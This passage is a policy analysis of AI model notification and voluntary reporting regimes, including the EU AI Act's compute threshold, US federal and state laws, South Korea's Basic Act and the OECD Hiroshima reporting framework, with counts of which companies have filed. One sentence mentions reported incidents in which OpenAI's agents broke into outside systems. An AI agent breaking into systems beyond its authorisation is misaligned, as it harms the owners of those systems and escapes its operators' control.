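For a little over a year, the United States had a federal reporting duty that was in some ways more demanding than the EU's. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, certain powerful models. Until the department set its own definition, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of red-team tests. The order also required reports from owners of very large computing clusters. These reports could have alerted officials to the capacity for a large training run before anyone had planned one.

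The Commerce Department proposed a permanent system in September 2024. Each quarter, companies would have told the department about any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent them questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. Larkfield would have had nothing to report, since its total compute is about a ninth of the American threshold. A company above the threshold would have had to provide much more information than the compute estimate that the EU requires.

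President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. A notification duty that rests on an executive order is easy to revoke. The states then legislated, but they used the compute threshold differently.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications, which Zhang cites as a sign that American states are beginning to regulate the training process. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is classed as "large" and has extra duties.

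A company that passes the threshold falls under SB 53, but it does not have to tell the state that it has passed. Most of its duties are to publish information. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and large ones must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. These documents are more like a Hiroshima report than an EU notification, except that they are compulsory.

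Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large frontier developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Those summaries could give the state some information about a powerful unreleased model, the case the EU's rules handle least clearly. But they depend on the company's own assessments, and the state may learn nothing about a model while it is still in training.

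New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act uses the same 10^26 figure and revenue limit as California's and is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to the state. They will also have to identify themselves and their owners in a statement filed with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. This comes closer to notification than anything in SB 53, but New York will learn only which companies develop frontier models, not when a company is about to train one.

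Other states may go further. Zhang describes an Illinois law on AI safety measures that covers development as well as deployment, but finds that the main disclosure duties in the state laws still take effect at deployment.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft federal legislation to replace them. Displacing SB 53 or the RAISE Act would still take an act of Congress or a court ruling. In September 2026, Zhang still treated SB 53 as current law.

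### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, combines a compute threshold with a duty to report to the government. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, alongside other conditions. Developers of systems that meet these criteria must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

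The Korean report covers what a developer has done about risk, so it is more informative than the EU's initial notice. But because it covers the results of safety work, it is less suited to warning a government of an upcoming large training run. Of the laws now in force in these four jurisdictions, only the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify a government before training a model it expects to pass a compute threshold.

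## Which developers each design can reach

The EU's rule applies to individual models, so a start-up with a dozen employees must notify the European Commission if it trains one with more than 10^25 FLOP and plans to sell it in the EU. A bank with 50,000 employees that runs its customer service on other companies' models has nothing to notify. The Hiroshima framework is open to organisations, so either could file a report if it is based in an eligible country.

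### Who may file a Hiroshima report

The OECD accepts reports from organisations based in a jurisdiction that meets at least one of three conditions:

- it is a member of the OECD;
- it is a member of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that now works within the OECD;
- it adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which contains a set of principles from 2019.

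The conditions overlap, because new GPAI members must adhere to the Recommendation, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Countries outside the OECD can also adhere. *AI Watch*, a guide to AI regulation by the law firm White & Case, reports that 46 governments had adopted the Recommendation by July 2021.

Organisations of any size or role can take part in the Hiroshima Process's voluntary reporting. Bogen and colleagues point out that the G7's founding documents include deployers as well as developers, although the Code of Conduct's title mentions only organisations "developing" advanced AI. They add that universities, civil society groups and public bodies may also take part. The OECD's definition of advanced AI is broad enough that it would probably include a spam filter, since it covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate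 outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

Some organisations cannot file reports because of where they are based, even though their countries support the process. The Friends Group of supporters had grown to 57 countries and one region when Bogen and colleagues counted 13 member countries whose organisations cannot file: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. They recommend opening the framework to the whole group, partly because several of these countries have significant AI development.

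The number may instead be 10, because Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus belong to the EU, and Bogen and colleagues are unsure whether the EU's own adherence to the Recommendation qualifies organisations there to report. If it does not, a Bulgarian developer with a large enough model would have to notify the European Commission but could not volunteer a report to the OECD. Indonesia and Thailand are applying to join the OECD, which would make their organisations eligible.

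Developers based in China appear to be ineligible, because China does not belong to the OECD or GPAI and does not seem to have adhered to the Recommendation. In 2019 it endorsed the G20's AI Principles, which draw on the OECD's, but that does not meet any of the three conditions. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan might be able to file its own report, since the OECD requires only that an organisation be "based in" an eligible place.

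This is a large gap for a framework about advanced AI. In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, listed four models from Chinese companies as trained with more than 10^25 FLOP: one from ByteDance, one from Huawei and two from Zhipu. The OECD's rules seem to prevent these companies' Chinese headquarters from reporting, even if they are willing.

### Foreign models on the EU market

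The AI Act applies to developers regardless of where they are located, but those outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market. Small developers of open-source models can be exempt from this requirement unless their model is in the systemic-risk category.

The rule can apply even to a developer that has never dealt with a European customer. Suppose a company in Shenzhen supplies a model to a company in Seoul, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in France. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once the app is sold there, and treats the Shenzhen company as the model's provider. If the model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the Shenzhen company has to notify the Commission.

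The Shenzhen company can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If the Seoul company sells the app in France anyway, it becomes the provider and may have to report a compute total for a model it did not train. If nobody brings the model to the EU, no one has to notify the Commission, however capable the model is. The Act therefore covers foreign developers that want European customers, probably including most of the largest American ones, but it can miss a powerful model built only for the Chinese market.

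### How many models pass the thresholds

Anyone can estimate which models a compute threshold should cover, although developers rarely publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI searched recent releases from companies with enough chips for very large training runs, the leading scores on common benchmarks, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. Its list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers, each trained with at least 10^25 FLOP.

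Epoch AI calculated compute directly where developers had disclosed enough, and estimated it from benchmark scores for many other language models. When it tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and calls ten speculative. It also found 22 models that are probably below 10^25 FLOP but might not be. The true total could therefore have been well above 33 or somewhat below it.

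Only two of the models had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the Californian, New York and South Korean rules. They were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Eight others had no numerical estimate.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a forecast for later dates, extrapolated from investment, chip price and performance, the length of training runs, the number of new models each year and how compute is spread among them.

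| Threshold | Date | Number of models | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Mid-2025 | 33, plus 22 uncertain | Count |
| 10^26 FLOP | Mid-2025 | 2, one of them speculative | Count |
| 10^26 FLOP | By 2026 | 10 | Forecast |
| 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 (range 10 to 80) | Forecast |
| 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2030 | Over 200 (range 61 to 528) | Forecast |

If the central forecast is right, about as many models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 as had passed 10^25 by mid-2025. The forecast covers only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used, highly cited or the best of their time. This restriction leaves out few models near the frontier but many at lower levels of compute. At 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models and considered 156 notable.

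In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months. Epoch AI's list of 33 models goes back to GPT-4 and covers the whole world, so the two figures are compatible if he meant new models.

An official EU count would differ from Epoch AI's. Like the Commission, Epoch AI tries not to count variants of one model separately, but its list includes OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which it thinks OpenAI probably built on another frontier model. The Commission might therefore count fewer models, and it would also leave out any that never reach the EU.

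### Capable models below the line and ordinary ones above it

A capable model can stay below the threshold if it is small, especially if its developer used distillation. Epoch AI believes that o1 and o3 passed 10^25 FLOP but that the smaller o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably did not.

An invented example shows how far below the threshold a distilled model can be. A developer has a large model that took 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 400 billion parameters for each token. The developer uses it to generate 2 trillion tokens of unpublished text for a small model with 30 billion parameters, which trains on 10 trillion tokens in all.

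Writing the text: 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the small model: 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Total: 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The European Commission's guidelines don't count the compute used to train the large model, so the small model's total is about a third of the threshold. The small model would enter the systemic-risk category only if the Commission designated it.

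Differences in efficiency cause errors even without distillation, as Epoch AI's test of its benchmark method shows. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU threshold, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10^24, but its scores suggested 4.6 × 10^24. Many models are within a factor of two of the threshold, so an error of that size can misclassify them, even though it is small compared with the gap between a chatbot from 2023 and one from 2026.

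The opposite error, covering unremarkable models, becomes more common as the frontier advances. Epoch AI's list includes Inflection-2, from 2023, at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and Metabrain, a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, at about 1.1 × 10^25. A new model with Metabrain's compute and abilities would be unremarkable today, but the Act's presumption would apply to it. Notification would be a small burden on its developer compared with the extra safety duties.

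The Hiroshima framework avoids both errors because it does not sort models. The developer of a small distilled model may file a report, and so may Aramco, since Saudi Arabia adheres to the OECD Recommendation. But the eligibility rules do not show outsiders which of them has the more capable model.

### Models that never leave the company

Companies often use their models internally before selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it publicly, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). A company may also keep a model for itself permanently, perhaps to help design its successors. Pistillo calls it "an open question" whether the EU AI Act covers internal use.

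The best argument that the AI Act covers models used only internally comes from its preamble. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model from the rules if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes this to mean that the exemption does not apply to such models. A model's compute could therefore bring it under the Act even if the company never sold access to it.

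Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that an internal model can count as "placed on the market". Companies usually build their internal models into systems with tools and permissions before staff use them. Under recital 97 of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that in-house models are outside the Act.

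There are serious arguments on the other side. Pistillo examines two exceptions in Article 2 of the Act, one for models developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and one for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could argue that using a model to design better models counts as research and development. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, which treat only some internal use as placing a model on the market, do not repeat the stricter position on systemic risk. A cautious company would notify, but one that preferred secrecy would have a respectable legal argument for not doing so, at least until the EU's Court of Justice rules on the point.

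The Hiroshima framework is simpler because its eligibility rules don't depend on whether a model is released. A company can choose whether to describe how it controls models that only its own researchers use.

### Products built on another company's model

Many of AI's effects depend on the product more than on the model inside it. A hospital may connect a language model to patient records, or a bank may let one approve loans. Neither has to notify the Commission under the compute rule, because neither trained the model. The AI Act's separate rules for AI systems may apply to these uses, but regulators cannot find them by counting training operations.

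Even companies that change a model substantially can avoid notification, because the European Commission normally exempts modifications that use less than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is nearly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore retrain Llama with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than enough to trigger notification for a new model, and normally have no duty to notify. The Commission expects few companies to use even a third of the original compute at present, and says it may change its approach.

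The Hiroshima framework is open to all these companies, and its wider scope is most useful here. But these companies often know little about the models they buy. Bogen and colleagues found that niche application providers and advisory firms had limited visibility into their suppliers and struggled with questions about data quality and risk. A hospital, for example, could explain who checks the model's advice but could not say much about how the developer trained the model.

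### Whether 10^25 is out of date

By mid-2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. France had a clear interest in a higher threshold. Epoch AI estimates that two models from the Paris company Mistral used 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded both.

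LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April, the Commission had not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi described the figure as a measure of what technology could do two and a half years earlier. Legislators amended the AI Act in July, but the main changes listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concern other matters, such as later deadlines for high-risk systems. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from that wider simplification of EU digital law.

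The European Commission can still change the threshold by itself, and states in its FAQ that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary". A new scientific panel also advises it on classifying models, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026).

The case for raising the threshold is that regulators will otherwise spend their time on ordinary models. Epoch AI concludes that any compute-based regulation must either raise its threshold over time or cope with a large number of models. But a higher threshold would worsen the problem of efficient models. Of the 25 models on the mid-2025 list with a numerical estimate of training compute, a threshold of 10^26 would have kept only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. It would have dropped the other 23, including recent models from leading companies, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

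Part of the difficulty is that the Act uses the same threshold for notification and for heavier duties. A low threshold is reasonable for a short notice that a model exists, because a needless notice wastes little time. Evaluations, incident reporting and strong cybersecurity are more expensive, so the case for limiting them to models near the frontier is stronger. Legislators could set a lower threshold for notification than for these duties, but the Commission cannot easily do so by changing the 10^25 figure.

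### A definition that includes almost everyone

The OECD's definition of advanced AI does not mention compute, model size or any particular training method, so the Hiroshima framework has no numerical threshold to update. When developers turned to distillation, longer reasoning and agents, the definition still covered their systems, and the OECD only had to add questions about agents to the reporting form. A supporter of the framework can fairly argue that this definition is more durable than a compute threshold chosen in 2023.

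The definition has lasted partly because it never separated advanced AI from other AI. If it includes a spam filter, the word "advanced" excludes little, and companies have to guess who the framework is for. Bogen and colleagues found that some specialised firms that might have benefited from the framework saw it as a forum for developers of foundation models, the large general models that others build on. TELUS Digital, however, filed a report and marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

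The breadth of the Hiroshima process also makes it hard to notice which organisations have not reported. Outsiders can ask the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list whether they have notified the European Commission. No one could draw up a similar list of organisations that ought to have filed a Hiroshima report, because it would include a large share of the companies in every eligible country. This does little harm while reporting is voluntary, since no organisation needs to know whether it must file. A government that wanted to make the reports compulsory would first have to decide which organisations must file, using some measure such as compute, revenue, users or test results.

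## Who has reported, and why

By 30 November 2026, 44 organisations had filed at least one Hiroshima report. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, a South Korean preparatory school and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Meta, xAI and all developers based in China had not filed. The OECD publicly lists each report with its country and date. The counts of reports, repeat filings and pledges in this section are our own, based on the OECD's lists.

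### Sixty reports in two rounds

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Other countries | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

The American figures for each year include one entry that is unnamed in the list's text. The 2025 entry is Google's. It has the same date, 18 April 2025, as Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), and Bogen and colleagues include Google in their table of first-round reports. The 2026 entry is almost certainly Google's too, an inference based on the name being missing in the same way.

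The countries at the top of the table are those whose governments promoted the process. Japan began it, and Japanese companies filed the most reports in the first year. No French organisation filed in 2025. The OECD then launched version 2.0 in Paris during France's G7 presidency, at an event organised by the technology-industry group Tech7. By the end of November, ten French organisations had filed. A host country can evidently recruit organisations quickly, so the totals are a poor guide to where companies develop advanced AI.

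Target dates also seem to have prompted reports, although they were not binding. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, gives the first round's target as 15 April 2025 in *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD's list dates five reports to that day, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* named 19 reporting organisations that month. Only six more followed in the rest of 2025, and CAIDP still counted 25 on 4 May 2026. Filing resumed with version 2.0. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September so that it could include them in its next analysis, and received 31 between June and September. It labels 16 as second-quarter reports, so those organisations presumably filed within about a month of the launch.

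Most reporters in the first round were big companies. Bogen and colleagues list 24 reporters in their table, and classify 18 as large, three as medium-sized and three as micro-enterprises. The table omits Infosys, a very large Indian technology company whose report is dated 29 December.

The OECD wanted smaller firms to report in the second round. Nineteen of the 35 reports from 2026 came from organisations that had not filed before. They include the freelance marketplace Malt, the Japanese health company Ubie, the advertising company Criteo and Jus Mundi, which offers AI for legal research. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, appears to be the only newcomer known mainly for training large general-purpose models. The second round therefore added a good deal of information about how companies use AI, but very little about who is training the largest models.

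### Who filed again

Sixteen of the 25 first-round organisations had filed a second report by the end of November. Three of the other nine had little time to do so. The Danish company Milestone reached the twelve-month mark on 15 October 2026, Amazon on 31 October and ABEJA on 18 November. The OECD has taken months to publish some reports, so any of the three may have filed already.

A fairer measure counts only organisations whose first reports were at least a year old. By the end of September 2026 there were 20 of these, and 14 had filed again. The six that had not were SoftBank, Preferred Networks, KYP.ai, ai21, TELUS Digital and West Lake, a small American research and education service. TELUS Digital's parent company, TELUS, did file again, so the group may simply no longer have wanted two reports.

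A repeat rate of 70 per cent is respectable for a voluntary scheme, though it covers only one renewal. Nearly all of the 14 that reported again did so more than a year after their first reports. The delay is weak evidence of reluctance, because the OECD was replacing the questionnaire at the time, and a company whose report came due in April 2026 had good reason to wait a few weeks for the new form.

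### Pledges and what came of them

The OECD also named the organisations that had pledged, by the launch in May 2026, to complete a version 2.0 report. Of the 55 named, 20 had filed by 30 November. The list has a gap where Google would appear alphabetically, and including Google would make the count 21 of 56.

Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among the 35 organisations that had pledged to report but had not filed. So were the consultancy Capgemini, the online retailer Zalando and many small French AI companies. The pledge set no binding deadline, and some of these organisations may be aiming for the OECD's next cut-off in January 2027. Amazon's record suggests that organisations may still file late. CADE named it among the major companies behind the first round, which had a target of April 2025, but Amazon's report came at the end of October.

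Fourteen of the 35 reports from 2026 came from organisations that were not on the list of pledges, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT. Anyone who used the pledges in May to predict the reports would have been wrong about most of the names. But unlike the list of reports alone, the pledges show which promised reports are missing. Because Mistral made a pledge, outsiders can fairly ask when its report is coming, which they could not ask of a company that never promised one.

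### The frontier developers

Whether voluntary reporting can substitute for notification depends far more on a few companies than on the rest. The table covers 11 prominent developers of large models. Its last column shows whether each has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act.

| Developer | Hiroshima report in 2025 | Hiroshima report in 2026 | EU Code of Practice |
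|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Signed in full |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Signed in full |
| Google | Yes | Yes (inferred) | Signed in full |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Signed in full |
| Amazon | Yes | No, but pledged | Signed in full |
| Mistral AI | No | No, but pledged | Signed in full |
| xAI | No | No | Safety and Security chapter only |
| Meta | No | No | Not signed |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Not signed |
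| Alibaba | No | No | Not signed |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | Not signed |

The last three are Chinese and appear to be ineligible to file a Hiroshima report, so their absence is not evidence of whether they would be willing. Of the other eight, five have filed, four of them twice. That is a good result for a voluntary scheme. But the three that have never filed train some of the largest models outside China, and a government relying on the reports would have none from them.

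Unfamiliarity does not explain all three cases. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) names 17 organisations and company divisions that helped to shape the framework, including Meta and Mistral. It also names Databricks, an American data and AI company, and Leonardo, an Italian defence company, neither of which has filed. Helping to write a questionnaire lets a company influence the questions it may later have to answer, without committing it to answer them.

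#### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a code with three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission accepts adherence to the code as a way of showing compliance, and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove it by other means. The OECD has no such legal benefit to offer, which may be why Mistral has signed the EU code but has not yet filed a Hiroshima report.

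Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first group of signatories in August 2025, after Meta had announced it would not sign. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 but only 21 in September. Eight names had gone and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. Most of the eight were little-known organisations, such as Lawise and the Cyber Institute, and none was a large model developer. The Commission gave no reason on its list. The code is meant for companies that provide general-purpose models, and perhaps some of the eight did not.

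Only six of the EU code's 21 signatories have also filed Hiroshima reports: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. IBM, another signatory, belongs to the community of organisations that support the Hiroshima process, but it has never filed a report. The overlap is much greater among frontier developers. Every company in the table that has filed a Hiroshima report has also signed the EU code. A Hiroshima report adds little work for those companies because they can reuse evidence they prepared for the EU.

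A signature does not prove that a company has notified the Commission of a model. The duty to notify comes from the AI Act and applies whether or not a company has signed, so it binds Meta as much as OpenAI. xAI's partial signature is suggestive, however. A company would have little reason to sign only the safety chapter unless it expected to have a model in the systemic-risk category, and a developer with such a model must normally notify the Commission.

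### Who has notified the European Commission

Very little is public about compliance with the notification duty. The Commission has not published how many notifications it has received, which developers submitted them or which models they cover. It also appears not to have issued the list of systemic-risk models that the AI Act requires.

The clearest public sign of who has notified the AI Office is the set of information requests it sent in August 2026. According to Zhang, they went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission did not release the full list. The AI Office could have used notifications, or press coverage and public estimates of compute, to choose who should get the extra questions on systemic risk that Mätzler describes. The requests therefore show that the office knows whom to ask, but not how many developers came forward without being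 asked.

Officials have said little even about products on open sale. At a press briefing on 11 September 2026, a journalist asked about the incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems. The Commission's spokesman replied that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. But the Commission would not say which versions of the two companies' models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the German technology site heise.

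No one outside the Commission can therefore calculate a compliance rate. Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP gives a rough idea of how many notifications to expect, but some of those models were never released in the EU, and developers of models already on sale there in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. A developer that has not notified may be breaking the law or may not have to notify yet. Because the number of notifications is unknown, the 44 known Hiroshima reporters do not show that the voluntary scheme has had the better response.

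### What companies hope to gain

The best evidence about motives comes from the Tokyo interviews. In April and May 2025, Ema and colleagues approached the first 19 organizations to report, and 11 agreed to talk: KDDI, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, NEC, NTT, Fujitsu and Rakuten from Japan, and Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google from the United States. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewees, most of whom had drafted their company's answers, spoke anonymously and as individuals. At a meeting in Tokyo in June, the researchers discussed their findings with most of the interviewees and with officials and academics.

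They found that companies had five different audiences in mind:

- international bodies such as the OECD and the G7, to which a report shows that a company follows emerging norms;
- governments and regulators, whose trust a company wants and whose future rules it hopes to influence;
- business customers and technical partners, who may use the report when choosing a supplier;
- the public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs;
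- the company's own staff, because preparing the answers makes departments explain to each other what they do.

Many interviewees mentioned the internal benefit, which is perhaps the least expected. A coordinator who has to describe how the company handles incidents must first find out who handles them. Bogen and colleagues likewise concluded that documentation in the first cycle had value inside companies as well as outside. Companies benefit this way even if nobody reads the report, but the benefit is likely to shrink with repetition, since a company learns less about itself when it updates last year's answers.

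Salesforce, which sells software and AI agents to other companies, has filed twice, and its business customers are an obvious audience for the reports. It gave its reasons in an article published by the OECD, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. It argues that a multinational client currently needs separate compliance documents for each country, even when the AI agent and its safeguards are identical. A common report could replace some of that paperwork and let customers compare suppliers. The article is advocacy, and so far no government appears to accept a Hiroshima report in place of its own requirements. But reducing paperwork is a believable reason for a supplier to file.

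OpenText, a Canadian software company that first filed in 2026, announced its participation in a press release. The release linked the report to Canada's standing as a leader in AI and to the country's voluntary code on generative AI, which OpenText had been among the first to sign. That message appeals to at least two audiences, OpenText's customers and the Canadian government.

The motive most relevant to compulsory notification is the wish to influence regulators. Some interviewees hoped a report would show they were ready for future oversight, or that governments would count it towards national reporting duties. These companies report partly because they expect legislation. If governments decided not to legislate because companies were already reporting voluntarily, they would weaken one of the reasons for reporting.

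The interviews can help explain why companies report but not why others decline, because all 11 companies interviewed had chosen to report. Seven were Japanese, and Japan's government had promoted the process heavily. The interviews did not include Anthropic or any of the smallest reporters. The researchers also do not say how many companies named each audience, so the study does not show which motive is most common.

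#### The dispute over ranking

At the June meeting, the researchers presented a set of criteria for judging reports, with a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly, and Ema and colleagues came to share much of their concern. They argue that a crude score could discourage companies from reporting or lead them to write reports just to score well. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. They would rather treat a report as "credit for transparency efforts" and leave audits and quality checks to other schemes.

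The researchers do not identify the objectors, who may have included officials or academics as well as companies. Any from reporting companies had an interest in the outcome, since a ranking would affect them directly. The objections are still a warning about how companies might behave. Companies can withdraw from a voluntary scheme at any time, and those expecting a low rank have the most reason to do so. But without comparisons, a careful company gains little over a careless one, because both receive the same listing and emblem. Several interviewees said that few people inside or outside their companies understood the framework's significance. One thought that interest from shareholders and institutional investors would be a strong incentive. Investors would presumably want to compare companies, though.

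### What a report costs

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the questionnaire takes three to four hours to complete, depending on how readily the information is available and how much internal coordination the organisation needs. Some of the companies in the Tokyo study could answer mainly by rearranging published material, while others had to collect new information and prepare further documents. Several Japanese companies found it a significant challenge to explain the process to the departments involved. Microsoft's first report ran to 60 pages, too many to write and clear with lawyers in an afternoon. The OECD's estimate is more plausible for entering answers that already exist.

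The US Commerce Department estimated that the compulsory reports it proposed in September 2024 would take about 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. It believed that no more than 15 companies then passed its thresholds. If all 15 had reported, they would have averaged about 330 hours each, roughly a hundred times the OECD's estimate for a yearly form.

The ratio exaggerates the difference between voluntary and compulsory reporting. The American reports would have been more frequent and more detailed, so the extra hours would have produced much more information. Making reporting compulsory adds little work by itself. The EU's brief first notice should take a company with good records no longer than a Hiroshima report.

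A form that takes several days of coordination may deter a firm with eight employees, and the OECD was sensible to simplify it. For Meta or xAI, the staff time costs very little compared with a single training run. If they are absent because reporting is a burden, the burden must be something other than staff time. A published report gives journalists, competitors and opposing lawyers statements to check against the company's conduct. It may also reveal that the company lacks a practice its rivals have.

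### Why a company stays silent

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, a seller who can prove the quality of a product will do so even if the quality is mediocre. Buyers assume that a seller with good news would share it, so they think less of one who says nothing. The best sellers disclose first, then those just below them disclose to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until only the worst have nothing to gain. In 1983, Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure and showed that some companies then stay silent because the better opinion they would earn is worth less than the cost.

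A small example shows how much depends on the observers. Suppose that the quality of companies' safety practices is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that a report reveals it exactly. Being thought one point better is worth one unit to a company, and reporting costs 10 units. A company of quality q therefore reports if

q − 10 > s

where s is the quality that observers assume a silent company has.

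Observers might begin by assuming that silent companies are average, so that s is 50. Every company above 60 then reports. The silent ones now lie between 0 and 60, with a true average of 30. Once observers notice this and lower s to 30, companies above 40 report as well. That reduces the average of the silent group to 20, which brings in companies above 30, and so on. The process stops when the assumption is correct. If companies below some level t stay silent, their average is t/2, and the company exactly at t gains nothing by reporting:

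t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20

| What observers assume about a silent company | Assumed quality | Which companies report | Share that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the worst possible | 0 | Those above 10 | 90% |
| It is typical of silent companies | 10 | Those above 20 | 80% |
| It is an average company | 50 | Those above 60 | 40% |

The cost of reporting is the same in all three rows, yet the share of companies that report is more than twice as high in the first row as in the last. With well-informed observers, the cut-off is always twice the cost, so halving the cost to 5 would lower the cut-off from 20 to 10. The OECD can reduce the cost by simplifying the form, as it did in version 2.0, but it has much less control over what the public thinks of a company that has not filed.

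The Hiroshima framework is probably closest to the last row. Observers can draw conclusions from a company's silence only if they know that the scheme exists and that the company could have reported. The Tokyo interviewees doubted that many people knew about the framework. The OECD defines advanced AI so broadly that thousands of companies could have filed but did not, and customers have no reason to think badly of them all. A Chinese company may be silent because the rules exclude it. Other companies publish safety documents on their own websites, and their customers may not care whether those companies also report to the OECD.

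Frontier developers are a partial exception. There are few of them, specialists watch them closely, and most of those eligible have filed, so an informed observer could reasonably ask what Meta and xAI have to hide by not filing. Some evidence suggests that the companies that haven't filed are weaker on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which has ever filed a Hiroshima report.

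That is what the theory predicts, but three companies are a small sample, and one of them appears to be ineligible. Meta, which has not filed either, rose from sixth place to fourth. An index of this kind may also give credit for publishing information, in which case a secretive company would score badly regardless of its practices. Mistral had also pledged to file, which would be odd for a company that wanted to hide its practices.

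In this model, resistance to ranking also makes it harder for observers to lower their opinion of silent companies, because they must first compare reports to form an opinion of the reporting ones. Anyone who asks for equal credit for every report is in effect asking observers not to make that comparison, which would leave them in the last row of the table. A company with middling practices then gains little from reporting, and one with good practices may not gain much either.

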